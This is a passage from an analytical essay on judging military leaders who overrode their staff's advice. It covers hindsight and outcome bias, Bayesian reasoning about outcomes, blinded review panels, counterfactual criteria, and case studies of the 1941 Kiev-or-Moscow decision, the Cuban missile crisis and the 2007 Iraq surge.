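The best-known legal rule against hindsight comes from the trial of Lothar Rendulic, who commanded the German army retreating from Finland into northern Norway in late 1944. He expected the Soviets to pursue him, and his troops burned houses and harbours across the province of Finnmark and drove out the inhabitants. The Soviets did not follow nearly as far as he expected. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the charge concerning this destruction, although it convicted him on others. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, one could well conclude the destruction had been unnecessary, but they held that they had to judge the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. Good Soviet troops were pursuing him, they could advance by several overland routes or land from the sea behind him, and he knew little about their intentions.

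An inquiry into an override can use the tribunal's rule about information but shouldn't use its threshold for guilt. The judges were deciding whether Rendulic had committed a crime, and they said that a commander can make a faulty judgment without being a criminal. An inquiry usually has to determine whether the judgment was faulty. The rule also depends on the commander having considered the facts available to him, so it would be little help to the leader in the river case who never opened the staff's paper.

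Clausewitz explained why critics can only roughly put themselves in the commander's place. Small circumstances and private motives are lost, or survive only in memoirs that may misrepresent them, so the critic lacks some of what the commander knew. The critic also knows things the commander didn't and can't set that knowledge aside. Commanders fill gaps in their intelligence with guesses, and the critic has to decide which guesses were reasonable while already knowing which were right.

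Clausewitz's judgment of Bonaparte's advance on Austria in 1797 depends on whose knowledge the critic uses. Bonaparte crossed the Alps towards Vienna partly to help the French armies on the Rhine, and this made sense given what he knew. But the Directory, the government in Paris, could know that the armies on the Rhine would not be ready to start for six weeks. With that knowledge the advance was extremely hazardous, because the Austrians could have used the time to bring troops over from the Rhine and beat him. A leader who overrides the staff is often in the Directory's position and knows things about allies or other fronts that the staff does not. The file therefore has to contain the leader's information as well as the staff's.

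Clausewitz let critics use the outcome to judge a decision, but only after they had weighed everything they could work out by reasoning. One example was Napoleon's march to Moscow in 1812, which could succeed only if Tsar Alexander made peace after losing the city. Napoleon had relied on beaten rulers making peace in 1805, 1807 and 1809, and each time they had done so. Clausewitz thought it arbitrary to conclude from 1812 that the earlier campaigns had been reckless. He also refused to treat 1812 as mere bad luck, because he did not think Alexander's firmness was unpredictable. He concluded that Napoleon had read his opponents correctly three times and wrongly the fourth, which critics know only from the outcome.

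The weak point is the claim that Alexander's firmness was predictable. Clausewitz made it years after the retreat from Moscow, and a critic with hindsight bias would say the same. A warning from before the invasion would be better evidence. Armand de Caulaincourt, who had been Napoleon's ambassador in St Petersburg, wrote that he warned Napoleon in 1811 that Alexander would sooner withdraw to Kamchatka than sign a peace in his capital. But he wrote this in his memoirs, after the invasion, so hindsight may have shaped his account too.

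### What a result is worth as evidence

There is a good argument against ignoring the result completely. Suppose an inquiry has no file at all, and knows only that a leader overrode the staff and that disaster followed. Suppose also that 70% of such decisions are sound, and that disaster follows 20% of the sound ones and 50% of the unsound ones. Out of 100 overrides we would then expect:

| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
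|---|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Unsound decision | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

Of the 29 disasters, 14 followed a sound decision. So the chance that this decision was sound drops from 70% to 14/29, or about 48%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(sound | disaster) = (0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.14 / 0.29 ≈ 0.48

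Someone who knows nothing else is therefore right to think worse of the decision after the disaster. But 48% is close to a coin toss, so the disaster doesn't show that the decision was bad.

If no disaster follows, the chance that the decision was sound rises from 70% to 56/71, or about 79%. A disaster changes the estimate by 22 points, and its absence by only 9. The rarer result always changes the estimate more, because the changes must average to zero when weighted by how often each result occurs. So the officers in Lipshitz and Barak's study were not necessarily mistaken to give more weight to failure than to success.

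How far the estimate moves depends on the difference between the 20% and the 50%. If chance plays such a large part in war that disaster follows 35% of sound decisions and 40% of unsound ones, the estimated probability that the decision was sound falls only from 70% to 67%. All these percentages are invented, and real ones would have to come from victories as well as defeats.

How the disaster happened is also better evidence than the fact that it happened. If the army by the river was lost because a freak thaw stopped the relief corps, the loss is no evidence against the leader and the estimate stays at 70%, because thaws are as likely after sound orders as after unsound ones. If the enemy did exactly what the staff's paper had warned of, the estimate should probably fall below 48%, since leaders who brush warnings aside are more likely to suffer such a defeat. Even then, the leader may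 have read the warning and reasonably accepted the risk.

### When the result should count for nothing

Baron and Hershey sort information by who has it. Actor Information is what only the decision-maker knew, Judge Information is what only the judge knows, such as the outcome, and Joint Information is what both know. The outcome should change the judge's view of a decision only when it helps the judge infer Actor Information. If the judge doesn't know what odds the leader faced, a disaster makes it more likely that the odds were bad. If the judge knows everything the leader knew, the outcome adds nothing to the assessment of the decision. For example, if the file establishes that the decision was sound, Bayes' rule leaves the probability that it was sound at 100% whatever the outcome.

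Suppose a panel has read the file and is 90% sure that the decision was sound. Whether the outcome should change its view depends on the reason for the remaining doubt. If some papers are missing and the panel suspects they contained a warning, a disaster is relevant. Assuming that 20% of sound decisions and 50% of unsound ones end in disaster, the panel should now be 78% sure. If the file is complete and the members doubt whether the town was worth the risk, the outcome should change nothing, because losing the army doesn't help them decide how much the town was worth. Baron and Hershey make the same point about a decision-maker's values in general.

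Few real files are complete, and no document records everything that Hitler and Rundstedt said to each other on 24 May. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are most useful when other information is scarce, especially when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead the people judging him, as a leader facing an inquiry usually does. A workable rule is that anyone who counts the result against a leader must name the gap in the file that it helps to fill. For example, a historian might write that the intelligence summary of 2 March is missing, and that the defeat makes it somewhat more likely that the summary reported the tank divisions. Others can then look for the summary.

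An army can still use the result when it plans, because even one outcome is some evidence about the odds. After losing two bridges in three days, it should revise its estimate of how long bridges last.

### A panel that does not know the ending

The students who thought they had ignored the outcome were still influenced by it, so asking an inquiry's members to disregard it is unlikely to be enough. It is safer not to tell them the outcome. A commentary on PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government health agency, recommends this approach for diagnostic errors, with an independent panel carrying out a structured review of the process of care.

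Someone who will not sit on the panel prepares its file, which contains only what existed when the leader decided: the staff's recommendation, the leader's alternative, the forecasts for each, the intelligence and how reliable it seemed, and whatever else the leader knew. Panel members will still guess the outcome, because they know that inquiries usually follow disasters. The organiser can make guessing harder by including other cases, some in which an override preceded a victory and some in which the leader took the advice. Changing names, places and dates helps disguise obscure cases, but any military historian would recognise a famous one such as Dunkirk from details like the canals. In a recent case, the panel can sometimes judge the decision before anybody knows the outcome.

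Each member then writes down, alone and before any discussion, the probability that each plan would succeed, a rating of the leader's decision on a scale like Baron and Hershey's, what they would have ordered, and what information was missing. The organiser collects the answers, reveals the ending, and asks the same questions again, keeping both sets of answers. If members' estimates of the chances at the time of the decision have moved towards what actually happened, that suggests hindsight bias. If those estimates have not changed but the rating has dropped, that is outcome bias. A member who changes a rating because the ending bears on information missing from the file should say what was missing.

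People remember their first answers, so a change within one panel will probably understate the bias. A second panel avoids this problem. Its members get the same file with the opposite ending, as Caplan and colleagues' reviewers did, and the organiser assigns people to the two panels at random. Suppose the first panel rated the order to hold the town at 1.0 before learning the ending and 0.2 after learning that the army surrendered, and the second panel, told that the army held out, rated it at 1.6. The 1.4-point difference between 0.2 and 1.6 measures how much the ending alone changes the ratings of people like these. The inquiry should use the 1.0 as its verdict, not the average of the other two ratings, because success and failure may not distort the ratings equally. The organiser should tell the second panel afterwards that the ending it was given was false.

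An ordinary board of five officers is too small for this comparison. By the usual calculation, each panel needs about 14 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Aiyer and colleagues found for the physician, and about 28 for a gap like the one they found for the patient. A service that can't spare that many people could pool several cases, as Caplan and colleagues did.

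Experts disagree even when they are not told the outcome. The Israel Democracy Institute describes an experiment in which scholars and 234 American and Israeli officers read the same two wartime scenarios and said how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The experts disagreed with one another, and the Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than the Americans. A panel drawn from one country's army may therefore agree partly because its members had the same training, so the organiser should recruit more widely and publish the spread of the ratings along with the average. The organiser should also keep the panel apart from the experts who later estimate how the rejected plan would have gone, since the roulette raters gave a man a lower rating merely because they had learned that the option he refused would have paid.

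## Describing what would have followed from the rejected plan

Once a panel has judged the decision, the inquiry can ask what difference it made. Anyone who blames an override for a defeat is claiming that things would have gone better without it, so the inquiry has to describe events that never happened. Many historians distrust this exercise. E. H. Carr called it a parlour game, and the political scientist Jack Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, summarizes the complaints that writers choose their starting points arbitrarily, guess at what follows, and tend to invent alternatives that suit the opinions they already hold. The inquiry can at least state its claim precisely enough for other people to find the weak points.

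### What "possible" means

The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished two uses of "possible" in a 1906 essay, which appears in English in his *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*. Someone who answers "possibly" when asked whether a train has already passed is admitting ignorance. A historian who says that a Persian victory at Marathon in 490 BC could have left Greece with a culture dominated by priests is claiming to know something. The claim rests partly on facts about the situation, for example that the Persians ruled other peoples through their national religions and that Greece already had oracles and mystery cults. It also rests on general rules about how people tend to behave in such conditions. Weber called an outcome objectively possible if the facts, with one of them changed, could have produced it according to those rules.

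In the river case, the claim that the army would have escaped depends on the fact that two bridges stood until 6 March, and on a rule about how quickly an army of that size can cross two bridges with enemy aircraft overhead. An inquiry can check either one, and a critic can dispute it.

Weber also allowed for degrees. He called an outcome the "adequate" effect of certain conditions if they would produce it in most of the combinations of other circumstances one can reasonably imagine, and a "chance" effect if they would not. So he thought a Persian victory could be expected to change Greek culture, but not that it had to. The escape of the army by the river was to be expected if it would have got across in nearly any weather and against most enemy moves, but would have been luck if it needed low cloud to ground the enemy's aircraft. Weber thought historians could compare such degrees but never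 put numbers on them, because they cannot observe the same situation repeatedly. An investigator who does give a percentage is reporting a degree of confidence, not a measured frequency.

### Six criteria, and the enemy

In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals in world politics. The criteria apply to three parts of a counterfactual: the event that changes, the result that should follow, and the general principles that connect them. The philosopher Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, examines each criterion and disputes several.

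| Criterion | What it asks of the writer | In the river case |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Say exactly what changes and what follows | "Most of the infantry is across by 6 March", rather than "the army escapes" |
| Cotenability | Use connecting principles that fit each other and the change | The enemy can't go on surrounding a town that the army has left |
| Historical consistency | Change as few well-established facts as possible | The leader accepts the staff's advice, but the army gets no third bridge |
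| Theoretical consistency | Use principles that agree with well-established theory | A rearguard has to hold off the enemy while the rest cross |
| Statistical consistency | Use principles that agree with known frequencies | The army crosses about as fast as similar armies have |
| Projectability | Draw predictions from the principles and test them elsewhere | If "retreating armies fall apart" is true here, other retreats should show it |

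Historical consistency, better known as the minimal rewrite of history, means that a counterfactual should change as little of the past as possible. Reversing an override usually meets this test easily, because the only change needed is that the leader approves the plan. Jack Levy adds that the closer the leader came to approving it, the smaller the rewrite. He also notes that the rule limits only the change itself, so a tiny change may have enormous consequences. He cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who would admit only alternatives that people at the time demonstrably considered. A written staff recommendation meets that standard.

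Virmajoki objects that the rule does not always hold, since a far-fetched change can still help explain what happened. But he accepts it as a working method, because a far-fetched counterfactual is hard to judge when nothing comparable has ever occurred. An inquiry that has to assign blame should probably keep the rule.

Cotenability is the requirement that the changed event be compatible with everything else the counterfactual keeps the same. Tetlock and Belkin illustrate it with the economist Robert Fogel's claim that without railways the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century. The philosopher Jon Elster objected to one way of supporting this claim, the suggestion that Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine earlier. He argued that a theory of invention that predicts cars fifty years early would surely predict railways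 too, but Fogel's argument assumes there were none.

Virmajoki thinks the criterion asks too much if it means that the principles must be able to explain the change itself. If there are 4,000 bacteria and they double every hour, we can still say that 8,000 would have become 16,000 an hour later, even though the doubling rule made 8,000 impossible at that moment. He prefers to imagine a surgical intervention that makes the change and leaves the rules as they are. This is sensible for an override. Analysts don't need a full theory of why the leader would have accepted the advice, but they do need to work out which other facts could have stayed the same if he had.

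The enemy's movements usually cannot be held fixed. Samuel Eliot Morison's complaint about critics who keep the enemy's moves fixed concerns cotenability. Tetlock and Belkin's list has no separate entry for the enemy, but later writers have added one. Levy asks investigators to consider strategic behaviour that might return history to its original course. The investigator should write down what the enemy would have seen of the rejected plan and when, what the enemy could then have done, and how one's own side would have replied. If the army starts crossing on 4 March, for example, the enemy commander may rush the bridges a day early, or may let the army go and take the town unopposed. Going beyond one or two rounds of this is seldom worthwhile, since each guess depends on the one before.

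### Three plans under one name

People who say the staff's plan would have worked may mean any of three plans. The first is the plan in the staff's paper, in which the army crosses in three nights and loses most of its heavy guns. The second is the plan as the army would have carried it out, with tired drivers, a traffic jam at the southern bridge and a corps commander who refused to abandon his guns. The third, which critics writing after the war often have in mind, avoids the road where the enemy's tanks turned out to be.

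To find out whether the override caused the loss, the investigator needs to estimate how the army would really have carried out the rejected plan, mistakes included, because real troops also made mistakes in carrying out the order to hold. The plan as written matters for judging the leader's decision, since that is what he had in front of him. A plan devised in hindsight can show what was physically possible, and a staff college may learn from it, but it would be wrong to blame a leader for rejecting a plan that nobody offered him.

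The leader would also have remained in charge after taking the advice. If he habitually interfered, the investigator can't assume that he would have accepted the withdrawal on 3 March and then stopped interfering.

### Kiev or Moscow, August 1941

The invasion of the Soviet Union began on 22 June 1941, and within a month Army Group Centre, under Bock, had reached the Smolensk area, more than 300 kilometres from Moscow. Hitler and the army high command then argued for weeks about where to go next. On 18 August the high command proposed in writing that Army Group Centre attack towards Moscow in early September, while the army groups to its north and south pursued their own objectives with their own troops. Hitler refused on 21 August, putting the Crimea, the coal and industry of the Donets region, the Caucasian oil supply and the isolation of Leningrad ahead of Moscow.

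Four days later armour from Army Group Centre turned south, and in September it met Army Group South's tanks behind Kiev. The Germans captured over 600,000 soldiers there, according to Megargee. The attack on Moscow, Operation Typhoon, began on 30 September. It achieved another huge encirclement, but got stuck in the autumn mud in mid-October and failed outside the city in December. Some of the critics were pleased with Hitler's choice for a while. On 5 October the army's chief supply officer, Eduard Wagner, credited him with the success in the south and marvelled at his military judgment. By 24 October Wagner thought the war could not end that year.

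The counterfactual supposes that Hitler approved the high command's proposal on 21 August. Rauchway objects that calling the invasion itself a mistake requires imagining a Hitler who was not a Nazi. That objection does not apply here, because Hitler could have turned to Moscow without giving up any of his aims. He had been undecided for much of the summer, and on 6 September he ordered the Moscow offensive himself. It is less clear what is supposed to have followed. Some writers mean that Moscow would have fallen in 1941, and others that the Soviet Union would have stopped fighting. Writers often present evidence that the city would have fallen as if it also showed that the state would have collapsed.

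#### Stolfi's case

R. H. S. Stolfi's *Hitler's Panzers East* (1991) makes the fullest argument that Hitler gave up a victory he could have won. Stolfi held that in August 1941 Army Group Centre was stronger than any force the Soviets could put in front of it and had weeks of dry weather ahead. He argued that it would have taken Moscow, which was the centre of government, a major arms producer and the hub of the railways. Without those railways, in his view, the Soviets could not have moved troops between the northern and southern fronts or rebuilt their armies.

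In Stolfi's scenario, the advance resumes around the middle of August, some weeks earlier than the high command proposed on the 18th. Hitler would have had to choose Moscow in July, when he was still ordering the armour elsewhere. Part of Stolfi's case therefore concerns an earlier decision. As a way to judge the refusal of 21 August, his plan is closer to a hindsight plan than to the one Hitler turned down.

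#### The armies on the flank

An advance on Moscow would have left the Soviet armies around Kiev to the south of Army Group Centre and behind its leading troops. According to HistoryNet, the main objection of the historian David Glantz, who has spent decades in the Soviet records, is that the usual scenario ignores what those armies might have done had the Germans not trapped them. The Germans captured 665,000 men, more than 3,000 guns and almost 900 tanks in the Kiev pocket. The National Interest's *Did Hitler Have Any Chance of Beating Russia During World War II?* (2019) adds that the same forces would have been available for winter counter-offensives.

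A defender of the Moscow plan can answer that these armies were poorly supplied and short of trucks, that Army Group South was still pressing them, and that Stalin had forbidden them to retreat. If they had struck north, they might have exposed themselves to an encirclement much like the real one. This answer is fair for September but weaker for December. By then Stalin could have moved many of them by rail, so the defender can't assume they would have stayed at Kiev.

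The outcome of an attack on Moscow would also have depended on how the Soviets reacted. According to Megargee, Halder and the other generals expected the enemy to commit everything to defending the city and lose it all. The plan therefore included a guess about the Soviet reaction, which may have been right, since Stalin did expect the next blow there and kept strong forces in its path. But the Germans would then have attacked where he was best prepared. Glantz notes that until early September the Soviets were wearing out their armies in attacks east of Smolensk. If the Germans had struck sooner, they would have met those armies in better condition. Glantz doubts that the Germans could have reached Moscow before the middle of October, when the rains began.

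HistoryNet considers the August decision too complicated to make a good counterfactual and rewrites Typhoon instead. In its version the mud never comes, the Germans drive straight at Moscow, and the city falls on 30 November. This scenario is easier to follow, but removing the mud is a substantial change, because it comes every autumn. The scenario also begins after the victory at Kiev, so it can't show whether Hitler's August refusal mattered.

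#### Trucks and railways

Supply is the next difficulty. Megargee writes that the number of working transport vehicles fell by 25 to 30% in the first month of the invasion, and that by late July the armies were complaining of shortages of fuel and ammunition. David Stahel argues in *Operation Barbarossa and Germany's Defeat in the East* (2009) that the armoured groups had lost so much of their strength by August that Germany could no longer win quickly, wherever Hitler sent them. In *Supplying War* (1977), a standard work on military logistics, Martin van Creveld estimated that in late August the Germans could have supplied perhaps 14 to 17 divisions in an advance on Moscow, and doubted that so few would be enough.

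The trucks did carry the armour to Kiev, a journey of comparable length, so part of Army Group Centre could still move a long way in September. But the force that turned south faced a weakly defended flank and had help coming from the other direction, whereas a force heading for Moscow would have had to break a prepared defence and then hold a city of several million people.

Writers on both sides judge the rejected plan by later events that the override had already affected. Those who favour the Moscow plan cite the speed of Typhoon in early October, when the Germans advanced up to 200 kilometres and took over 685,000 prisoners. By then, however, the Soviet armies around Kiev were gone and those near Smolensk had exhausted themselves. Their opponents cite the state of the German army in early November, when the average infantry division was at 65% strength and the average armoured division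 at 35%, but some of those losses came from the march to Kiev and from Typhoon itself. Evidence from early September is more useful than either, because the actual campaign had not yet diverged very far from the one the rejected plan would have produced.

The events of October are still evidence of how the high command would have carried out its own plan. Megargee lists three things that halted Typhoon: new Soviet defences on which 440,000 civilians had worked, the rain, and the Germans' decision to broaden their front instead of concentrating on Moscow. He attributes that decision to overconfidence. The same high command would probably have been tempted to broaden its front in September too, after a first success. This is a good reason to doubt that it would have carried out the plan well, even if one likes the plan itself.

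#### Would the fall of Moscow have ended the war?

Stolfi's argument requires that capturing Moscow would have paralysed the Soviet state. The National Interest cites Glantz and others, who hold that Soviet military and political strength was broadly based and did not depend on the city. It adds that the Red Army had plans to fight on if Moscow fell. HistoryNet notes that industry east of the Urals was growing and that Stalin was unlikely to surrender over the loss of a city. The government was already preparing to move to Kuibyshev on the Volga. Megargee's mobilisation figures also suggest that the Soviets could have kept fighting. By 1 August they had 401 divisions despite losing 46 since the invasion, though most of the new ones were badly trained.

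Weber would have asked for a general rule about what happens to countries that lose their capitals. France asked for an armistice within days of losing Paris in 1940, but the Germans had already broken its army. China lost Nanking in 1937 and fought on for eight years. Russia lost Moscow in 1812 and won, but its capital then was St Petersburg, which Napoleon never reached. None of these is a close match. Neither Russia in 1812 nor China in 1937 relied on a single railway hub to move its armies, as the Soviet Union relied on Moscow in 1941, and this difference is the best argument Stolfi's side has. Still, the precedents give little reason to expect a Soviet collapse.

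HistoryNet notes that 18 fresh divisions from Siberia reached the Moscow front after a Soviet spy reported that Japan would attack southwards. If Moscow had fallen in September, Japan might have been tempted to attack Siberia, and those divisions might have stayed there. According to The National Interest, even Japanese successes in Siberia would probably not have drawn enough Soviet attention away from Germany to be decisive. HistoryNet suggests that capturing Moscow might have brought the Germans an earlier disaster, because the winter counter-offensive would have found them further forward and tied to the city.

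| Question | What the claim of a thrown-away victory needs | What its opponents need |
|---|---|---|
| Flank | The armies around Kiev stay there or fail when they attack | Enough of them reach the flank, or Moscow, in time |
| Supply | The Germans can supply a force strong enough to take Moscow before the mud | They can supply only a force too small to take it |
| Soviet reserves | New divisions arrive too late or too weak to win the city back | New divisions stop the Germans or trap them there |
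| End of the war | The loss of Moscow paralyses the railways, arms production and the government | The Soviets go on fighting from further east |

The claim that Hitler's refusal lost Germany the war requires everything in the middle column to be true, so an opponent only has to refute one row. The last row is its weakest point. Whether Moscow would have fallen is a more open question, and a historian can reasonably think it might have while doubting that the refusal lost Germany the war.

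### Four steps at 80%

The table contains four steps, and a chain of steps is less likely than any one of them. Suppose that each step has an 80% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones have. The probability that all four succeed is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

A historian can be fairly confident of every step in the story and still have to conclude that the whole story probably would not have happened. Someone who gives each of Stolfi's first three steps an 80% chance, but a Soviet collapse only 30%, should give the whole story about a 15% chance. These percentages are invented, but the same multiplication applies to any figures.

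The chance that each step succeeds depends on whether the earlier ones have. If the trucks last as far as Moscow, they are more likely to last a few weeks longer, so a later step may be more likely to succeed than it looked at the start. An investigator who estimates each step separately and then multiplies the estimates will often get too low a figure.

The plan may also reach its goal by another route. Suppose the staff's withdrawal in the river case has four steps, each with an 80% chance of success, but the army still has a 20% chance of escaping if any step fails, perhaps because the enemy is slow. Its total chance of escape is then 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.20, or about 53%. For the same reason, a loosely stated result such as "most of the army escapes" is more likely than a detailed one such as "the army crosses in three nights and counter-attacks on 12 March", because more routes lead to it.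 Levy recommends giving enough detail for others to test the claim, but not so much that it becomes improbable.

The real events also formed a long chain, and in August 1941 nobody would have thought the exact sequence of Kiev, Vyazma, mud and December frost likely. A low probability for one detailed alternative therefore doesn't show that the real outcome was inevitable. The investigator should compare equally broad outcomes, such as the probability of any German victory in 1941 under each plan.

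### What happens when experts spell out the alternatives

People seldom multiply the probabilities of the steps in a story. A detailed account of tanks entering Moscow gives them more to picture and more reasons to believe it. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow tested how this affects professional observers of world politics.

The studies that measured experts' existing habits of thought found that those who were strongly committed to a general theory of history and liked to have questions settled were more likely to deny that an outcome they had already explained could easily have gone the other way. Such experts are poor judges of a rejected plan. If they believe the Soviet Union was bound to win, for example, they will dismiss any alternative version of August 1941.

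The experiments exposed the opposite error. In one, experts looked back at the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and estimated how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one had been at successive points. When they judged all the violent endings as a single possibility, their estimates for peace and violence added up to only slightly more than 100%. When they judged six kinds of violent ending separately, the six estimates added up to much more than the single one, and the total with peace rose well above 100%, which is impossible because the crisis had to end either peacefully or violently. A similar experiment on the rise of the West gave a similar result.

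Nobody knows how close the crisis came to war, so the experiment can't show whether the experts' estimates were more accurate before or after they described the violent endings in detail. It does show that the amount of detail alone can change an expert's estimate. Describing alternatives can still help, because, as Levy reports, people who have considered other possible outcomes are less inclined to see the real one as inevitable. But a judge needs to keep the added detail from inflating the probabilities of those alternatives.

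The remedy is to make the probabilities add up to 100% and to describe both outcomes in equal detail. Suppose a panel member gives the staff's withdrawal a 60% chance of saving the army and a 40% chance of losing it. The organiser then asks for the chances of saving the army with all its equipment (25%), without its heavy guns (35%), and with a third of its men left behind (20%). These total 80%, and the undivided 40% for loss brings the sum to 120%. Scaling everything down to 100% raises the withdrawal's chance of success from 60% to 67%, although the panel member has learned nothing new.

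If the organiser also asks about three ways to lose the army, the member might give 20% to bombed bridges, 20% to a defeat on the road and 15% to an enemy crossing upstream. The answers now total 135%, so the chance of saving the army is 80/135, or 59%, almost exactly the original answer. Real answers won't match this closely. If splitting both sides still changes the estimate a lot, the member should explain which of the possibilities they had overlooked.

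An inquiry can do the same with whole narratives. For 1941, one writer could describe the September offensive taking Moscow, and another could describe the Soviet armies from Kiev cutting the offensive's supply road. The two accounts should be equally long and include a similar number of dates and place names. Panel members should read both, half of them in the opposite order, and the writers should not help estimate the probabilities. The inquiry could also ask a separate group for a single estimate before they read any account. If that group says 30% and the readers say 50%, the inquiry should report both figures and ask the readers which new facts, rather than vivid details, changed their minds.

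## Gathering evidence about a plan that was never carried out

Some claims about a rejected plan are much easier to check than others. In the river case, nobody can observe the army crossing the bridges on 4 March, but an investigator can find out how many enemy aircraft were in range that day, how long other armies took to cross under attack, and what officers do when they play out the withdrawal on a map. The firmest evidence concerns conditions that already existed when the leader decided, because the override had not yet changed them.

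### Enemy records: Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 21 October General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), urged President John Kennedy to order an air strike and possibly an invasion. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued for a naval blockade. McNamara recalled, in an account published by the Arms Control Association, that most of the 17 or 18 people present favoured the attack. Kennedy chose the blockade. On 27 October the Chiefs again proposed air strikes and an invasion. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

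The peaceful ending doesn't show that the attack would have gone badly. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* includes a memorandum that Taylor sent Kennedy on 2 November, when generals who doubted Khrushchev's promise were still pressing for an invasion. Taylor called the invasion plans "adequate and feasible" as long as nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons. The planners expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days if no such weapons were used, but Taylor wrote that there was no experience on which to base an estimate if they were.

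On 25 October, American analysts spotted launchers for the Luna, a short-range rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead, but they did not know whether the warheads had reached Cuba. In January 1992 General Anatoly Gribkov, who had planned the Soviet deployment, told a conference in Havana that the warheads had arrived. Later Soviet evidence indicated that there were nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, including cruise missiles 15 miles from the American base at Guantanamo. Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*, adds that for about ten days after 28 October the Soviets still planned to leave these weapons on the island. Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that American intelligence missed these weapons and that the Soviet troops numbered more than 40,000, several times the American estimate.

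This is strong evidence against the Chiefs' plan, because the weapons and troops were there whichever option Kennedy chose. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened after a landing. Gribkov also said that there were only nine tactical missiles and that Soviet commanders in Cuba could fire them without further orders. But in a telegram of 27 October that came to light later, Moscow forbade its commander in Cuba to use any nuclear weapon without its approval. According to the National Security Archive, the number of weapons, the rules for their use and even their dates of arrival puzzled scholars for years. The telegram doesn't settle what would have happened, because a commander under bombardment who had lost contact with Moscow might have fired anyway. Taylor's advisers predicted on 17 October that the Soviets would not start a general war over Cuba. Historians cannot confirm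 this from any archive, because Khrushchev never had to decide how to answer an invasion.

An investigator should treat the first disclosure from a former enemy as provisional. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how Soviet, American and Cuban participants met at conferences from the late 1980s, and often brought documents that others could use to check their memories. Which evidence is relevant also depends on the question. The warheads help show the harm an invasion would have caused, but a panel judging Taylor's advice should see only the photographs of the launchers and his caveat about nuclear weapons.

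### Similar plans tried at other times: the Iraq surge

Sometimes the investigator can find another occasion when people tried something close to the rejected plan. In January 2007 President George W. Bush ordered about 30,000 more soldiers to Iraq, an increase known as the surge. General George Casey, the commander there, had wanted to hand the fighting over to Iraqi forces, and the Joint Chiefs had doubts about sending more troops. The Middle East Forum's *Assessing the Surge in Iraq* records that the administration also rejected the plans of the Iraq Study Group, a bipartisan panel, and replaced Casey with General David Petraeus. Petraeus moved soldiers out of large bases and had them patrol on foot among the people they were protecting. American military deaths fell from 126 in May 2007 to 23 in December, and civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 to around 500.

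Violence in Iraq might have fallen without the surge. Sunni tribes in Anbar province began turning against al-Qaida in Iraq, their former ally, in the autumn of 2006, in a movement known as the Awakening. The Americans later paid such fighters $300 a month each as "Sons of Iraq". In *Testing the Surge*, Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro looked for earlier attempts by Sunnis to change sides, to find out whether the Awakening would have worked without the surge. They found four.

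| Attempt | American support | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Albu Nimr tribe, 2004 | A dozen Special Forces soldiers | Al-Qaida killed many tribesmen and the alliance collapsed |
| Hamza Brigade, spring 2005 | An operation nearby that nobody coordinated with the brigade | Al-Qaida drove it out of its home town by September |
| Desert Protectors, autumn 2005 | Training and equipment | About a third resigned when told to serve away from home |
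| Anbar People's Council, from late 2005 | Places in the police, but no protection for its leaders | Al-Qaida killed almost half the founding elders by late January |

Biddle and colleagues conclude that the Awakening would probably have failed too if the surge had not protected it. The four failed attempts are better evidence that protection mattered than that extra troops did. During the last two, the Americans had 150,000 to 155,000 soldiers in Iraq, more than was usual before the surge. The successful Awakening began before the reinforcements arrived, in an area where Colonel Sean MacFarland was already using methods like those of Petraeus. Nobody tried those methods across the country without more troops, so the four failures can't show whether that would have worked.

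In a further test of whether the surge could have succeeded without the tribes, Biddle and colleagues compared violence before and after the Sons of Iraq formed in each of 38 areas, using military records of 193,264 violent incidents and interviews with 70 coalition officers. On average, violence fell each month by 2.5% of its peak level in the three months before they formed and by 5.8% in the three months after. It fell faster afterwards in 24 of the 38 areas. If the decline were equally likely to speed up or slow down, chance would produce 24 or more about 7% of the time, so the count alone is only moderate evidence. The pattern was clearer where the Sons of Iraq formed before August 2007, when the fighting was generally heaviest. Violence in those areas had been rising and then fell by more than 8% of its peak level a month.

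The researchers decided against using a regression to estimate the effect of troop numbers across all areas at once, because they found no variation in troop numbers or methods that they could plausibly treat as independent of the violence. If commanders send more soldiers to the worst districts, for example, a simple comparison can make soldiers look like a cause of violence. The researchers concluded that the surge and the Awakening were each necessary but that neither was enough on its own, as a Belfer Center policy brief summarises.

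Minkov and Tikuisis dispute this in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*. Using the same kind of incident records, they found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. Another rival theory is that the killing stopped because Sunnis and Shiites no longer lived side by side. Biddle and colleagues reject it because Shiite militias that had cleared mixed districts of Baghdad went on to attack Sunni ones, and still had targets left when the violence fell. According to Musings on Iraq's *Critique of "Testing The Surge," Article Misses Major Factors That Reduced Violence* (2012), Biddle and colleagues wrongly describe the fighting in Baghdad as an unrelenting battle for territory. Their account of that fighting rests entirely on interviews with coalition officers, who knew more about their own operations than about the militias' plans.

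None of the four failures was a test of what Casey or the Iraq Study Group had recommended. They are evidence that tribes without protection would have lost, so a defender of the rejected plans would have to explain how those plans would have protected the tribes. Every argument from similar cases is limited in this way, because even the closest available case differs from the rejected plan.

### Wargames: the Sandhurst invasion of England

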